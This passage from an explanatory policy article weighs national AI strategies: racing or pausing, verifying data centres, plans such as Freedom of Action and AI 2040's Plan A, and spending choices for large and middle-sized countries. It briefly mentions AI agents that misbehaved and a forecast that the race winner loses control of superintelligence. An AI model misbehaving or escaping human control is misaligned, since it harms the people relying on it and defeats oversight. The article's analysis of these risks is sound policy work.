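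If first place is worth less than everything, with W at 0.7 instead of 1, the switches for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Evidence against the dominance claim is therefore also evidence that countries could agree to stop, provided their governments believe that evidence.

Because C compares disaster with the value of winning, the result depends on which disaster a government imagines. A C of 9 seems low for human extinction, while even 1 is far too high for a month of computer failures. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less clear among governments than among researchers.

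The model assumes that a pause removes all risk, which may make pausing look better than it is. It also treats each country as a single player that moves only once. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the one-round version of Root's game, which leaves out shared dangers, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other.

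### What if a rival cheats?

A government that promises to pause can't be sure that its rival will. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with evenly matched states and C at 5, pausing remains the better choice unless the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to cheat. With C at 2, racing becomes better once the chance of cheating reaches 21 per cent. A government that is only moderately worried about disaster therefore needs good inspections before it agrees to pause.

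Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train their best models and to serve customers. Rodriguez and Cox give more specific reasons for optimism in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of a proposal by the AI Futures Project. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, and then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Smuggled chips would not be enough for a secret project to keep up. These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, but it would cost far less than companies already spend on data centres.

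Without inspections, a country or company could still stop alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that a careful AI company that stopped would leave the lead to less careful ones. He thinks it should stay ahead until it is close to superintelligence, then "burn the lead" by using its last months of advantage for safety research. This requires the company to know when it is close, and to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

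Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

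A country can also slow down without stopping. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) proposes running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. Going more slowly might not add much delay, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations that its AI agents misbehaved.

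Parrack's ratio of nine to one is higher than the five to one that Segal's figures for May 2025 imply, and large sales of American chips to China would reduce the ratio. But even at five to one, the United States would have room to slow down a little, which weakens the argument that it must hurry.

### Plans for a future that nobody can predict

Some strategists have tried to write plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout borrows from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The plan would fund a more resilient AI industry and defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. For example, a data centre with its own backup power could keep running after an attack on the grid. But the plan works only if a country can survive coming second, and these measures wouldn't be enough if a four-month lead were decisive.

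Freedom of Action, which RAND published in September 2026, is broader. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that it would put money into four things:

- AI safety, and help for people whose lives AI disrupts
- tools to monitor AI at home and abroad and to verify agreements
- security agencies that are ready for AI
- crisis plans, and training for citizens, firms and officials

The aim is to keep seven strategies available. They include American dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide moratorium, and self-sufficient settlements protected against hostile AI. RAND's choice among them would depend on how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether a decisive advantage is possible, and whether one country can suppress another's programme.

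Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the United States needs to spend a lot of money to keep these options open, and compares its present policy to improving a car's engine while buying no brakes. But pursuing one option can undermine another, since openly racing for dominance would make a moratorium much harder to negotiate. The plan also depends on officials recognising which future they are in while they still have time to change course.

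The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, relies on a much more specific forecast. The project expects AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and expects whoever wins the race to build it to have little lead and to lose control of it. It presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

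Under the deal, all AI research would become public, so nobody could win with a secret discovery, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Each superpower would also build new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the compute they had added since signing it. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, governments would auction permits for new compute and robots and share the proceeds among citizens.

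Plan A is the most demanding of these plans, because it needs two rivals to agree and most of the AI industry to give up its secrets. A reader of *AI 2040* objected on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that nobody can take back research once it is public, so a plan that governments could amend later would be safer. The deal's 2029 date is another weakness. If superintelligence is decades away, the deal would hold back useful technology for little benefit. But it may come too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the project itself forecast in November 2026.

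| Strategy | Main spending | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons | A country can survive coming second |
| Freedom of Action | Safety, monitoring, security agencies, crisis plans | Officials can tell which future they are in, in time to act |
| Plan A | Verification, monitored data centres, open research | Superintelligence is near but not imminent, and China will agree |

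Freedom of Action and Plan A rest on different forecasts, but both propose funding ways to find out what other countries' AI can do. That makes this spending easier to defend than spending that only one of them proposes.

### When is it worth building early?

Sullivan and Feldman test policies against eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether superintelligence is achievable, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They suggest considering a new Manhattan Project only in the world where all three answers are yes. If each answer were equally likely to be yes or no, and independent of the others, that world would have a one-in-eight chance. They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, then look for policies that also work in other worlds or that they can reverse.

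A government can apply this advice to a single project by comparing the cost of building too early with the cost of building too late. If p is the chance that the country will need the project, building now is better when

p > waste ÷ (waste + cost of delay)

Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a $5 billion power station for new data centres. If the data centres never come, homes and factories might still use half its output, so the waste is $2.5 billion. If they do come and there is no electricity for them, the country might lose $2 billion a year for the five years it takes to build a station, or $10 billion in total. Building now is worthwhile if the chance of needing the station is above 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 10), or 20 per cent.

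Suppose the government spends the same $5 billion on chips. Chips age quickly, so if nobody needs them for several years, the waste might be $4.5 billion. If the government does need them and has none, it might lose $1 billion while it rents some and waits for delivery. Buying now is worthwhile only if the chance of needing them is above 82 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they show how the same forecast can justify building a power station without justifying a stockpile of chips.

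A government can often cut both costs by paying for the slow early steps. It could choose a site, get planning permission and design the grid connection for a small part of the full price, then wait for better evidence before starting construction.

### What should a superpower buy?

For the United States or China, the value of each kind of spending depends on how AI develops:

| Spending | If AI levels off | If powerful AI spreads quickly | If the first country keeps its lead | Risk of waste |
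|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pays | Pays | Pays if ready in time | Low near cities and industry |
| Skills | Pays | Pays | Pays less if AI does the work | Moderate |
| Adoption | Pays | Pays most | Pays | Moderate |
| Security | Pays | Pays | Essential | Low |
| Evaluation | Pays a little | Pays | Essential | Low |
| Chips | Pays a little | Pays | Pays most | High |
| National frontier model | Probably doesn't pay | Probably doesn't pay | Pays only if it changes who leads | Very high |

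The case for spending fast is strongest for security and evaluation. The theft of a model can't be undone, so it has to be prevented. Parrack thinks AI companies are not on course to withstand a hostile government and would probably need official help, so public money would add something that private money doesn't. Evaluation is valuable partly because it improves other decisions. A team that spent $100 million a year testing AI would pay for itself if it had a 1 per cent chance each year of stopping a mistaken $10 billion programme.

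Electricity supply comes next, because it takes years to build and has many other uses. Those other uses depend on location. People in Chicago would use a new power line whatever happened to AI, but a gas plant beside an abandoned data centre in the desert might have no customers.

Adopting AI is worthwhile in all three futures. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, likewise expect the gains in national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces. But governments can easily adopt it badly. A tax office that signs a ten-year contract for today's best model will be stuck with it when something better and cheaper comes out next year. A shorter contract would let the office switch, and clean data and staff who can check the AI's work would still be useful with the new model.

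Public money for chips and frontier models is hardest to justify in the United States, where companies already buy more than any government programme would. A subsidised chip factory is a better investment than a stockpile of chips, because it can make newer designs and it protects against the loss of Taiwan's factories. China has a stronger reason to subsidise chips, since export controls keep it from buying the best ones abroad.

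### What should a middle-sized country buy?

A country such as Spain or Canada has almost no chance of changing which country leads. If that chance is one in a thousand instead of 30 per cent, the 2.7 per cent in the first example becomes about 0.009 per cent. Even if the dominance claim is true, such a country has little reason to join the race. Its best reasons to spend are to use AI well, to protect itself and to have something to bargain with.

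| Spending | A sensible purchase | When it pays | Risk of waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid connections and power that industry also needs | All futures | Low |
| Skills | Engineers and managers who can adapt foreign models | All, though less if AI does the adapting | Low |
| Adoption | AI for hospitals, small firms and public offices | All, if foreign suppliers keep selling | Moderate |
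| Security | Protected networks, and plans for working without AI | All futures | Low |
| Evaluation | A small expert team that shares results with allies | All futures | Low |
| Chips | Enough to run essential services | If foreign suppliers cut access or raise prices | High beyond that |
| National frontier model | A share in a joint project | If several countries pool enough money and chips | Very high alone |

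Adopting AI too late would be costly even if AI never became superintelligent. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth, a country that started using it five years after its neighbours would be about 5 per cent poorer than them until it caught up. It could avoid that loss by adopting AI invented elsewhere as early as they did.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that coping with AI accidents can become a national advantage. A port that can go back to paper for two days when its AI scheduler fails loses far less than one that has to close. Jackson's proposals include steps for firms, infrastructure operators and local governments, so a country doesn't need a frontier laboratory to carry them out.

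The argument for a national frontier model is about independence. The British politician Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines sovereignty in AI as the ability to design, train, run and secure foundational systems, and says that access to someone else's is not enough. A foreign company could raise its prices or obey an order to cut off a customer. But a country that keeps copies of good open-weight models, and enough chips to run its hospitals and tax system on them, gets much of the same independence for far less money than building a frontier model.

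Published models would not protect other countries if the leading country built superintelligence in secret and nobody published anything close to it. A middle-sized country's own model would almost certainly not protect it either, because the model would be years behind. The Netherlands would get more from its control of chip-making machines, which the leader might still need, than from a model of its own.
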